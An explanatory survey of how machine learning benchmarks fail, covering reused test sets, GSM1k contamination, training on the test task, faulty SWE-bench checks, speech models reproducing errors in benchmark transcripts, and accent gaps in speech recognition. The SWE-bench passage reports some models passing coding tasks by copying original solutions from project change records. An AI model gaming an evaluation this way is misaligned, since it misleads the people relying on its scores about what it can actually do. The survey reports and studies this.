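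The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which describes the work of Hardt's group, treats why rankings hold up so well under heavy reuse as a still-open question. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) introduces an interview with Hardt by summarising his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

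Hardt thinks rankings were easier to trust in the ImageNet era than they are for language models. Nobody outside the company that built a language model knows how much of its training data resembled the test, so a worse model may rank higher because it was trained on more of that kind of data. His remedy is to give every model the same additional training on material for the task just before the test. This evens out the preparation, but it ranks the models by how well they perform after the extra training, and the released versions may rank differently.

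Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses the third, so A leads with an average place of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models join, coming last on the first two tasks but finishing between B and A on the third. A's average place worsens to 2.0 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Hardt argues that this sensitivity necessarily increases as the tasks become more diverse, which is a problem for benchmarks that aim to cover everything a model can do.

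Rankings also need someone who can recognise the better answer, which gets harder as models become better than the people who grade them. Using language models as judges introduces a bias in their own favour. Statisticians can correct for this bias with a small number of human labels, but Hardt reports that when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

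## Fresh test sets: whether gains survive new questions of the same kind

If existing models score as well on a second test built the same way as the first, they haven't merely memorised the old questions, and developers haven't merely tuned the models to them. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the new questions may be more difficult.

### A second ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the steps that had produced the test images of ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, that had been uploaded around the same time as the old ones. They paid Mechanical Turk workers to pick out the images that matched each label. The new test, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

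Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. When the best ImageNet model had five guesses per image, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Recht and colleagues divide such a fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = tuning to the old test + difference in difficulty + luck of the draw

With 10,000 images, luck should account for no more than about one point. To separate the other two parts, they compared older models with newer ones. Newer models came out of a longer series of experiments on the same test images, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose the least. On ImageNet the accuracies followed the line

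new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so a model that was 10 points better on the old test was about 11 points better on the new one. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69. The models also kept almost the same order.

In relative terms, though, the gains were smaller on the new test. Between AlexNet and the best model in the study, the error rate fell from 43.5% to 17.1% on the old ImageNet test, a reduction of 61%, and from 56.0% to 27.8% on the new one, a reduction of 50%.

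### Why the new images were harder

Recht and colleagues suspected that accuracy had dropped because of how workers had selected the images. They recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as matching its label, and built three versions of the new test from the same pool of photographs. ImageNetV2 matched the old test's distribution of selection frequencies, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on it than on the old test. With images that at least 70% of workers had picked, accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the old test. With the ten most-picked images in each category, it was 2.1 points higher. The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, yet the choice of images changed average accuracy by 14 points, about the full range of accuracy among neural networks developed after AlexNet.

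In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain why the version that copied the old frequencies did not turn out equally difficult. About ten workers had judged each image, so each measured frequency was partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in 1,024 will land heads each time and look just like a rigged coin. In its next ten flips, that fair coin will probably land tails at least once.

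ImageNet's makers had already filtered out confusing photographs, while the new pool still contained many. A new photograph's high measured frequency was therefore more likely to be too high by chance than the same figure for an old photograph. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found average frequencies of 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. The original measurements had been 71% for the old test and 73% for the new one.

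After correcting for this bias, they estimated that only 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point fall remained unexplained. Tuning to the old test could account for some of that, but so could other differences between the photographs. The correction doesn't undermine the evidence that models that did better on the old test also tended to do better on the new one.

Both studies leave open the possibility that reuse of the old test may have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the order and the slope intact. Kaggle's contests offer a cleaner check, because the organisers usually divide one collection of test items at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but on the private part only at the end. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the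 two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each, and found little or no sign of overfitting in most. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one point of accuracy.

Most of the exceptions had an obvious cause. In one contest, the organisers split brain recordings from seven people by person instead of at random. In another, the test had only 400 public items and 100 private ones. For ordinary contests, then, reusing a test set does far less harm than the worst-case bounds allow. But Kaggle's contestants never saw the test labels, whereas a language model's training data may include a public test's questions and answers.

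### New arithmetic problems

GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a counterpart called GSM1k at the data company Scale AI. To avoid using language models, they had people write every problem, with three GSM8K problems as a guide. The writers produced 2,108 problems, which other people then solved without seeing the answers, and 1,419 passed this check. After a further audit and a selection to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 remained.

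Zhang and colleagues tested whether the two sets were equally difficult. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models that can't have trained on GSM8K, because they were released before it, did about equally well on both sets. The new problems were slightly easier, if anything, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain lower scores on them.

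Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and of the models from the French company Mistral scored lower, as did many lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time scored about the same on both tests. When a model scores around 80% on two tests of about 1,200 questions each, chance alone can make its scores differ by about 3 points, so the largest drops are real, but chance could explain a gap of a point or two.

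Scores generally fell more for models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test. But they could still solve new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but got more than half of GSM1k right, about as many as a Llama 2 model with over 25 times as many parameters.

The leading models' scores held steady, but GSM8K may still have been in their training data. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have removed the test from that model's data alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

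An easier way to get new questions is to turn each old one into a template and fill in different numbers every time. Zhang and colleagues cite work that did this with MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, and found signs of substantial contamination even in leading models. So the good result on school arithmetic may not extend to harder tests. However, templates produce only variations on existing problems.

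Secrecy protects a fresh test only for a while. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k's questions to the companies' servers, so they held back some extra problems in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, which would end its use as a fresh test for models trained afterwards.

### Training on the test task

A model can be well prepared for a test without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Developers may add question-and-answer exercises to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, in which the model trains on the test items themselves and not just on material of the same type. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues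 regard the practice of training on the test task as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it can make comparisons between models misleading.

They compared 56 language models that had been through pre-training only, some trained before November 2023 and some after. The tests were GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

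where r is the score from guessing, C is training compute, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ measures the newer models' lead at equal compute. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then applied Hardt's remedy of giving every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. On both tests the newer models' lead fell to about half a point, which was not statistically significant. In a separate experiment they gave this kind of training only to copies of the older models. The copies gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' original lead.

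Memorised questions could produce a similar lead, so the researchers changed the test's format but kept its content. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. Under this method, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the answers and asked the model to choose one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. If those models had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats. On MMLU, the lead almost vanished when the researchers stopped listing the options. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions but didn't clearly have more knowledge.

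GSM8K has no multiple-choice options to remove, but GSM1k offers some indirect evidence. The largest drop on GSM1k was 8 points, less than half of the newer models' 19-point lead, so memorised questions probably explain only a minority of that lead. The newer models had become better at such word problems. Practice on similar problems makes a model more useful to anyone who wants word problems solved, whereas skill at choosing among listed options adds nothing to its knowledge.

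A fresh test can't detect this kind of preparation, because practising on 600,000 word problems helps a model equally on GSM8K and GSM1k. Fresh questions can show whether a model has learned the task or memorised the test, but not whether its skill extends beyond that task.

This also affects estimates of how fast methods improve. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much the best accuracy at each level of compute had risen since November 2023. After they gave every model the same preparation, the improvement was about one-sixth as large. This measure leaves out one benefit of the newer models, which were often smaller for the same training compute and so needed less compute to run. For example, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters nearly matched Llama 2 with 70 billion.

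### Coding tests with faulty checks

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic checks to determine whether a model has fixed a bug. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create this version of the test, advised developers to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test) had checks that rejected correct solutions.

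OpenAI also found signs of contamination. The problems come from public projects that many model developers train on, and every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some of them. Contamination and overly narrow checks make each other worse, because when a check accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally capable model with a different solution fails.

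OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks taken from public and private projects. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026 OpenAI audited this test too, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. According to the news site The Decoder, some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. The testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

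If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. It may have guessed what a vague task required, or found the original solution. The audit doesn't show how much of the rise from 23.3% came from such cases. Much of the rise probably reflects better programming, but the score doesn't measure the share of realistic tasks that a model can complete.

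### Speech models that repeat a benchmark's mistakes

Errors in an answer key can also help detect score gains that come from peculiarities of a test instead of better transcription. If a reference transcript differs from what the speaker said, a model that follows the audio should produce different words from the transcript. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues at Hume AI, a voice company, used this idea to study 11 open speech models in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026). They call such gains benchmark optimisation.

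Their main material was VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament speeches whose reference transcripts contain many errors. They looked for these errors by finding places where four accurate speech models all disagreed with the reference in the same way. When they scored one of the four, they used the errors on which the other three agreed. This method flagged 1,113 errors, affecting about 3% of the words. In a sample that people had also checked, 93% of the flagged errors were among the human corrections.

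Lebryk and colleagues then used three probes:

- **Wrong references.** They counted how often each model reproduced the reference's error instead of the words in the recording. VoxPopuli's transcripts often leave out an audible "thank you, Mr President", for instance.
- **Silenced numbers.** They cut a spoken number out of the recording and checked whether the model still wrote it. Numbers are hard to guess from the rest of a sentence.
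- **Spelling switches.** VoxPopuli writes "Mr" and LibriSpeech writes "Mister", though the two sound the same. Lebryk and colleagues measured how often a model matched each benchmark's spelling and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always writes "Mister" gets 0%, and one that picks at random gets at most 50%.

They also collected parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training, and prepared them in the same way as the VoxPopuli recordings. The table gives the rates for the first two probes on the old and new recordings.

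| Model | Wrong references reproduced, VoxPopuli | Wrong references reproduced, new recordings | Silenced numbers written, VoxPopuli | Silenced numbers written, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere-Transcribe | 30.4% | 12.2% | 18.5% | 7.4% |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 23.3% | 15.0% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
| Higgs-Audio-v3-8B | 21.1% | 16.8% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Granite-Speech-4.1-2B | 20.8% | 11.7% | 5.1% | 6.2% |
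| Phi-4-Multimodal | 18.8% | 19.3% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 9.2% | 9.1% | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Moonshine-Streaming | 5.6% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 3.5% | 12.8% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 2.8% | 14.4% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Whisper-Large-v3 | 2.5% | 7.1% | 8.3% | 6.2% |

The six models that most often reproduced errors in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts also had the lowest word error rates on it, at 5.4–5.8%, while the other five were at 6.5% or above. Part of this link is automatic, because agreeing with a wrong reference lowers the measured error rate. The top six reproduced 22% of the errors on average, and the other five reproduced 5%. If the errors affect 3% of the words, that difference would lower the top group's word error rate by about half a percentage point relative to the others. The smallest gap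 between the two groups is 0.7 points, so benchmark optimisation could account for a good part of the top group's lead.

Whisper had the lowest rate, even though the choice of panel could have favoured its members and Whisper wasn't one of them. The models came out in nearly the same order on errors that people had identified, but the rates were higher, at 52% for Cohere-Transcribe and 8% for Whisper.

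On the new recordings, Cohere-Transcribe reproduced far fewer transcript errors than on VoxPopuli, Phi-4 reproduced as many, and four of the five models with low rates on VoxPopuli reproduced more. The new transcripts contain different errors, some of which may be easier to make without any exposure to VoxPopuli, so comparing the top six models with the others is safer than comparing one model's rates on the two sets. On average, the top six reproduced errors at a rate 17 points higher than the others on VoxPopuli but only 4 points higher on the new recordings, so most of the difference seems specific to VoxPopuli.

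The silenced numbers provide weaker evidence. Cohere-Transcribe clearly wrote more of them on VoxPopuli than on new recordings, but most of the other differences are small. Guessing from context doesn't seem to explain this result. Lebryk and colleagues found that Cohere-Transcribe recovered 27% of a separate selection of 92 VoxPopuli numbers, and 36% of the 62 that were hardest to predict from the text. On LibriSpeech, the best-scoring models recovered up to about 40%.

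As a further check, they measured how much the rest of the recording helped a model find the missing number:

audio lift = [log p(number | recording) − log p(number | silence)] / number of characters

A positive value means that the recording made the number more likely even though the number itself had been removed. This lift could come from the meaning of the surrounding words, so the researchers tested the same sentences read by a synthetic voice. For four models, including Cohere-Transcribe, the lift fell almost to zero. Since the words were the same, the extra lift on the benchmark recordings must have come from how they sounded.

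In the spelling probe, six of the 11 models matched both benchmarks' spelling of "Mister" more often than expected by chance. Eight did so for pairs such as "any one" and "anyone", although LibriSpeech contains both forms. Those eight had apparently linked spellings to groups of recordings within LibriSpeech.

### How a score can rise without ordinary transcription getting worse

Most of these models seem to have learned to leave out "thank you, Mr President" only when a recording sounds like VoxPopuli. When a generic synthetic voice read the correct text, Cohere-Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Granite reproduced the errors in the reference transcripts only 1–2% of the time. Much of the behaviour returned when the text was read by synthetic copies of the voices in the benchmark's test set.

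Adding unrelated speech had a similar effect. Lebryk and colleagues attached eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of each VoxPopuli recording. Cohere-Transcribe's rate of reproduced errors fell from 30% to 6% and Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 5%, while Granite's hardly changed. When the researchers instead attached eight seconds of VoxPopuli to synthetic copies of new parliamentary speakers, five models' rates were 4 to 10 points higher than when they attached other speech.

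They could also switch the behaviour off in some models by removing a pattern in the network's internal signals that distinguished recordings with VoxPopuli attached from recordings with other speech attached. This cut Cohere-Transcribe's rate to 4% and Parakeet's to 1%, but did not change Phi-4's. In the models where it worked, error rates rose against the original references but fell by 25–40% against the corrected ones, so these models had been able to transcribe the recordings more accurately than they did.

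Phone calls and dictated messages don't trigger the model's benchmark-specific habits, so it can transcribe them as well as it otherwise would. Its gain of about half a point on VoxPopuli then neither helps nor harms its users.

How the models acquired these habits is unclear. About 40% of VoxPopuli's test speakers also appear in the public version's training set, but models reproduced 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for the rest, so familiar voices alone don't explain the habits. Most of the models with high rates had trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR, which had a low rate, had trained on 40 million. More varied data may make such habits less likely, though the models differ in many other ways. The habits might also have come from developers repeatedly choosing the versions that scored best on the benchmark.

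Lebryk and colleagues recommend keeping the main test sets private, and separating training and test data at least by date or speaker. Even with these precautions, a test on new parliamentary speeches doesn't measure how well a model transcribes dinner-party conversation or an unfamiliar accent. Researchers often create harder conditions by adding noise or echo to recordings from old benchmarks, but models may still reproduce errors from the original transcripts. With added noise, Canary-Qwen's rate of reproduced errors fell from 22% to 3%, while Cohere-Transcribe's stayed at 29%. A noisy copy of VoxPopuli would therefore still give Cohere-Transcribe credit for reproducing those errors.

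## Speech tests across accents, noise and subject matter

A gain that holds on new recordings of the same kind may still disappear when the speaker has a different accent or sits across a noisy room. In October 2017, two months after Microsoft matched IBM's stricter human score on Switchboard, Hannun listed in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* what claims of human parity left out.

Results on Switchboard left several problems open, starting with accents and background noise. Switchboard also recorded each caller separately, so systems never had to separate two people talking at once. It didn't test echoing rooms, compressed audio or speakers of very different ages. The comparison with people was limited too, because listeners can normally use the topic, the speaker's face and their knowledge of the speaker to help them. The record-setting systems also read each utterance in both directions,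 so they couldn't finish the first stage of processing until the speaker had stopped talking.

### Training on one kind of speech

Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, measured how badly a speech recognition system can do on data unlike what it was trained on. They trained one network design on each of five public collections of English speech, and then on all five together. The table gives the word error rates, without a language model, for four of the single-collection networks and the joint one. In Common Voice, volunteers read out sentences from Wikipedia. CHiME-6, which none of the networks had trained on, consists of conversations in people's homes, recorded by distant microphones.

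| Training speech | LibriSpeech clean | TED talks | Common Voice | Switchboard | CHiME-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 2.7% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 27.6% | 79.6% |
| TED talks, 452 hours | 12.4% | 7.9% | 36.7% | 23.6% | 70.5% |
| Common Voice, 693 hours | 36.3% | 47.0% | 15.4% | 46.9% | 77.9% |
| Telephone calls, 2,300 hours | 14.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% | 6.9% | 67.0% |
| All five, about 4,500 hours | 2.5% | 5.7% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 56.9% |

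The network trained on LibriSpeech made ten times as many errors on Switchboard's telephone calls as on audiobooks. A network trained on telephone speech had an error rate of 6.9% on the same calls, so they were not that hard for a network of this design. The network trained on all the datasets together did better than each single-dataset network on that network's own test, so training on more varied speech did not reduce accuracy here.

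CHiME-6 is the better test of transfer, because the joint network had trained on the other four kinds of speech. The joint network made 15% fewer errors on CHiME-6 than the telephone network, but it had also trained on about twice as many hours of speech. In Baidu's Deep Speech 2 experiment, doubling the data from 6,000 to 12,000 hours without changing the mixture cut errors on noisy speech by 15%. The improvement on CHiME-6 could therefore come from more varied data, more data, or both.

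A system that does better on LibriSpeech can even do worse on conversational speech. In *ASR4REAL*, Riviere, Copet and Synnaeve (2021) tested nine open models and Google's commercial service, and reported the median speaker's error rate. Google's service had the highest rate of the ten on LibriSpeech's clean part, 6.9%, but the lowest on Buckeye, a set of recorded conversations, at 21.9%. The model with the lowest LibriSpeech rate, 2.15%, had an error rate of 34.5% on Buckeye.

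Error rates also differed widely between groups of speakers. Riviere and colleagues note that Koenecke and colleagues found significant gaps between white and African American speakers in 2020. The Riviere study used CORAAL, a collection of interviews with African Americans from a range of social backgrounds. Google's median error rate rose from 21.9% on Buckeye to 58.1% on CORAAL, and that of the most robust open model rose from 27.4% to 36.7%. The two collections differ in more than the speakers' ethnicity, so these figures don't isolate a racial gap. Within CORAAL, the open model's error rate ranged from 25.2% for upper working class speakers to 43.9% for lower working class speakers, and all ten systems did worse on the lower working class group.

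Some of the errors came from adding a language model to the speech model. One of the speech models had an error rate of 55.6% on CORAAL by itself and 109% with its usual language model, which its developers had built from audiobooks. The language model made almost no difference on accented speakers reading aloud (7.23% without it and 7.34% with it).

### Whisper and varied training data

OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, tested on a large scale whether varied training data helps. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. About 117,000 hours were in languages other than English and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations, leaving roughly 438,000 hours of transcribed English.

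Many transcripts on the internet are the output of other speech recognisers, and a model trained on them could learn their mistakes. The team therefore discarded transcripts with signs of machine output, such as text entirely in capitals or without commas. They also checked that the audio and text were in the same language, and removed sources on which an early version of the model had suspiciously high error rates. They then cut the audio into 30-second pieces and trained a Transformer, a standard design chosen so that a better architecture couldn't explain the results.

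Unlike most earlier systems, Whisper was tested on every benchmark without first being trained on that benchmark's training data. The table compares it with wav2vec 2.0, a model tuned on LibriSpeech that has the same error rate as Whisper on LibriSpeech's clean part. AMI is a set of recorded meetings.

| Test | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
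| LibriSpeech other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% | 62% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% | 70% |
| CORAAL | 35.6% | 16.2% | 54% |
| Switchboard | 28.3% | 13.8% | 51% |
| CallHome | 34.8% | 17.6% | 49% |
| AMI, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% | 54% |
| AMI, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% | 46% |
| CHiME-6 | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61% |

Over these and four other tests, leaving out LibriSpeech's clean part, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average. Without LibriSpeech's harder part, which is close to wav2vec's training material, the figure is about 58%. This reduction is larger than Baidu's 43%, but it did not show up on LibriSpeech's clean part, the field's favourite benchmark.

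Radford and colleagues argue that speech systems could beat people on a test and still do much worse than people elsewhere because the human and machine scores measure different skills. A person who transcribes LibriSpeech has usually had no practice on it, so the human score measures how well general listening skills carry over to audiobooks. The score of a model trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech measures how well it learned to transcribe audiobooks. The best LibriSpeech models matched or beat a human transcriber on LibriSpeech but made about twice as many errors as the human on other datasets, while the best Whisper models were about as accurate as the human on both. On 25 varied recordings, four professional transcription services were only a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper.

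The size of Whisper's lead depends somewhat on the scoring. Before comparing transcripts, the team removed differences of style with a program it had developed by looking for places where the usual scoring penalised Whisper unfairly. The team warns that this program may suit Whisper's style better than other models'. Any such advantage could hardly account for a fall in error rate from 29.9% to 9.0%, but it could matter for smaller differences. Whisper also remained far behind specialist systems on the tests they were built for. Its error rate on Switchboard was 13.8%, against 5.5% for IBM's 2017 system, although part of that gap comes from Switchboard's transcription conventions, which Whisper had never seen.

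Whisper needed a large amount of training data as well as variety. A medium-sized version trained on a random 0.5% of the data, or 3,400 hours, had an average error rate of 30.5% on English tests. The rate fell to 14.4% with 13,600 hours, 10.9% with 54,500 hours and 9.9% with all 680,000 hours. The first fourfold increase in data more than halved the errors, but the last increase, of more than twelvefold, cut the remaining errors by only 9%. The team suggests that the model may have been too small or too briefly trained to benefit from the extra data, or that English transcription was approaching the limit of human performance.

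### Accent gaps between 2021 and 2025

If training on larger and more varied collections of speech helps everyone, the gap in error rates between standard and other accents should close as new systems come out. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025, including three versions of Whisper. They tested the systems on eight datasets that the developers had not used for evaluation. In each dataset, they measured the gap in error rates between the accent with the highest average error rate and mainstream US English, or standard southern British English in a dataset from Britain and Ireland.

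Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish speakers compared with southern English ones, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Metzger and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the systems' release dates and the size of the gap, which is −1 if the gap shrinks with every release and 0 if there is no trend. It was significantly negative in only two of the eight datasets, at −0.75 for the Irish speakers and −0.60 for Vietnamese speakers in a different set of read sentences. The system that did best on those Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. The Irish gap widened again with each of the last few releases and ended at 9.2 points, its average for the whole period.

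Later systems were sometimes far worse than earlier ones. On one set of short sentences spoken by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS, released in May 2023, had an error rate 65 points higher than the second version of Whisper, released five months earlier. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen was a leading system on the Open ASR Leaderboard in 2025, but its error rate was 10 points higher than that same version of Whisper's on Nkore speakers reading *The Little Prince*. When one speaker said "draw me a sheep", Whisper transcribed it correctly, while Canary-Qwen wrote "turn me a say".

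Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of benchmarks. Developers use benchmarks both to show progress and to check that a system built for a new purpose hasn't become worse at its old one. Only 12 of the 61 tests in the developers' reports explicitly addressed accents. Developers could easily miss a drop in accuracy for Nkore speakers, even though almost any of the tests would show one for US English.

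The 16 systems are not successive versions of one product, and someone happy with Whisper in 2022 could have kept using it, so the dramatic figures need some care. The largest drops come from comparing Whisper with MMS, which Meta built to cover more than a thousand languages. At least seven of the twelve systems that followed Whisper's second version were built mainly for something other than the best possible English transcription. Four of these were Carnegie Mellon University's attempts to reproduce Whisper with public data.

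Choosing the worst accent also makes the gaps look larger than they are for a typical speaker. Metzger and colleagues chose it from the same results they reported, so an accent could be selected partly because the speakers sampled happened to score badly. Four of the eight datasets come from one collection of 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, about five per background. For the only dataset of unscripted speech, the US English comparison was a single recording by one member of the team.

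When later systems did worse than earlier ones, their error rates rose by significantly more points on average for the selected non-standard accent than for US English in six of the eight datasets. For Nkore speakers on one test, the average increase was 14.1 points, compared with 2.7 for US English. These are absolute differences, however, and if a system makes, say, 50% more errors for everyone, the error rate rises by more points for the accent that already had the higher rate. A larger increase therefore doesn't show that developers have neglected an accent more than before, although it does mean many more wrong words for its speakers.

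The lack of a clear decline is more striking because an equal relative gain for everyone would also have shrunk the absolute gap. With only 16 systems, though, a rank correlation must be stronger than about −0.5 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline in the other six datasets.

### The best system instead of the latest

Metzger and colleagues don't separately report the trend for the best system available each year, which matters most to someone who can choose any system. Their individual results are mixed. A later system did best on Vietnamese speakers, but Whisper, from 2022, beat Canary-Qwen, from 2025, on Nkore speakers.

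In June 2026, Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026) released *GigaSpeechBench*, a collection of recent YouTube recordings. They ran 15 systems on ten hours of speech in each of six English accents. Whisper's third version, from November 2023, is the baseline for measuring progress since then.

| Accent | Whisper, third version | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | GPT-4o Transcribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
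| Chinese | 17.3% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 66.1% |
| Indian | 7.9% | 7.2% | 11.8% | 17.1% |
| Japanese | 17.6% | 15.7% | 25.6% | 38.6% |
| Filipino | 13.7% | 11.7% | 20.1% | 38.0% |
| Scottish | 27.2% | 24.3% | 36.4% | 43.6% |
| Singaporean | 14.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 35.9% |

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus made fewer errors than Whisper on every accent, but the reductions were between 9% and 25% over about two and a half years, far slower than halving every year or two. Six of the other 14 systems, including OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe, did worse than the older Whisper on all six accents. Newer releases can therefore do worse on accented speech even when they don't cover a thousand languages. *GigaSpeechBench* has no matching recordings of standard English, so it measures the errors for each accent but not the gap between accented and standard English.

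Several members of the *GigaSpeechBench* team work for Alibaba, whose systems had the lowest error rate on all six accents. In July 2026, Hume AI, the voice company behind the study of benchmark optimisation, tested about 40 systems on private recordings in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026). The results partly agree with those of *GigaSpeechBench*. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which had beaten Whisper on five of the six accents, was the best open model overall. But Scribe, which had lost to Whisper on all six, came first on Hume's accent test.

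The two tests use different speakers and different rules for cleaning up transcripts. Hume's has only ten clips for each of 23 accents, about an hour of speech in total, so a few speakers who are hard to transcribe could change a system's result for one accent. Rankings for "accented English" seem to depend a good deal on whose accents the test makers collected.

Results for larger groups of accents are more reliable. For the ten best systems in Hume's comparison, error rates ranged from 4.4% to 7.0% on native speakers and from 6.6% to 13.0% on speakers from places such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used as a second language. Ayllon and colleagues report that the second rate is usually 1.5 to 2 times the first. The gap between the two groups was 2.2 percentage points for Scribe and 8.0 for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, so the choice of system can matter more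 than several years of general progress.

### Everyday recordings, noise and distance

*GigaSpeechBench* also lets readers directly compare results on clean and difficult speech in the same language. For Indonesian, Tu and colleagues ran many of the same systems on Common Voice, on FLEURS, which consists of sentences read aloud, and on their own recordings of spontaneous speech from YouTube.

| System | FLEURS | Common Voice | YouTube |
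|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, third version | 6.2% | 8.1% | 27.4% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 2.9% | 3.9% | 22.9% |
| Google Chirp 3 | 3.4% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.1% | 6.0% | 38.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 10.4% | 10.7% | 25.5% |

Scribe made 53% fewer errors than Whisper on the read sentences of FLEURS, but only 16% fewer on YouTube recordings. GPT-4o Transcribe went from 34% fewer errors than Whisper on FLEURS to 39% more on YouTube, while Azure went from much worse than Whisper to slightly better. A company that used FLEURS results to choose a system to transcribe YouTube recordings would have done reasonably well with Scribe or Chirp and badly with GPT-4o Transcribe. The YouTube recordings combine casual speech, background noise and several speakers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each.

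The AMI meetings in Whisper's table vary only the microphone, with recordings from headsets and from a single microphone further away. Moving to the distant microphone added 31 points to wav2vec's error rate and 20 to Whisper's, multiplying them by 1.8 and 2.2 respectively. Whisper was much more accurate with either microphone, but its training had helped less with distance than with other difficulties.

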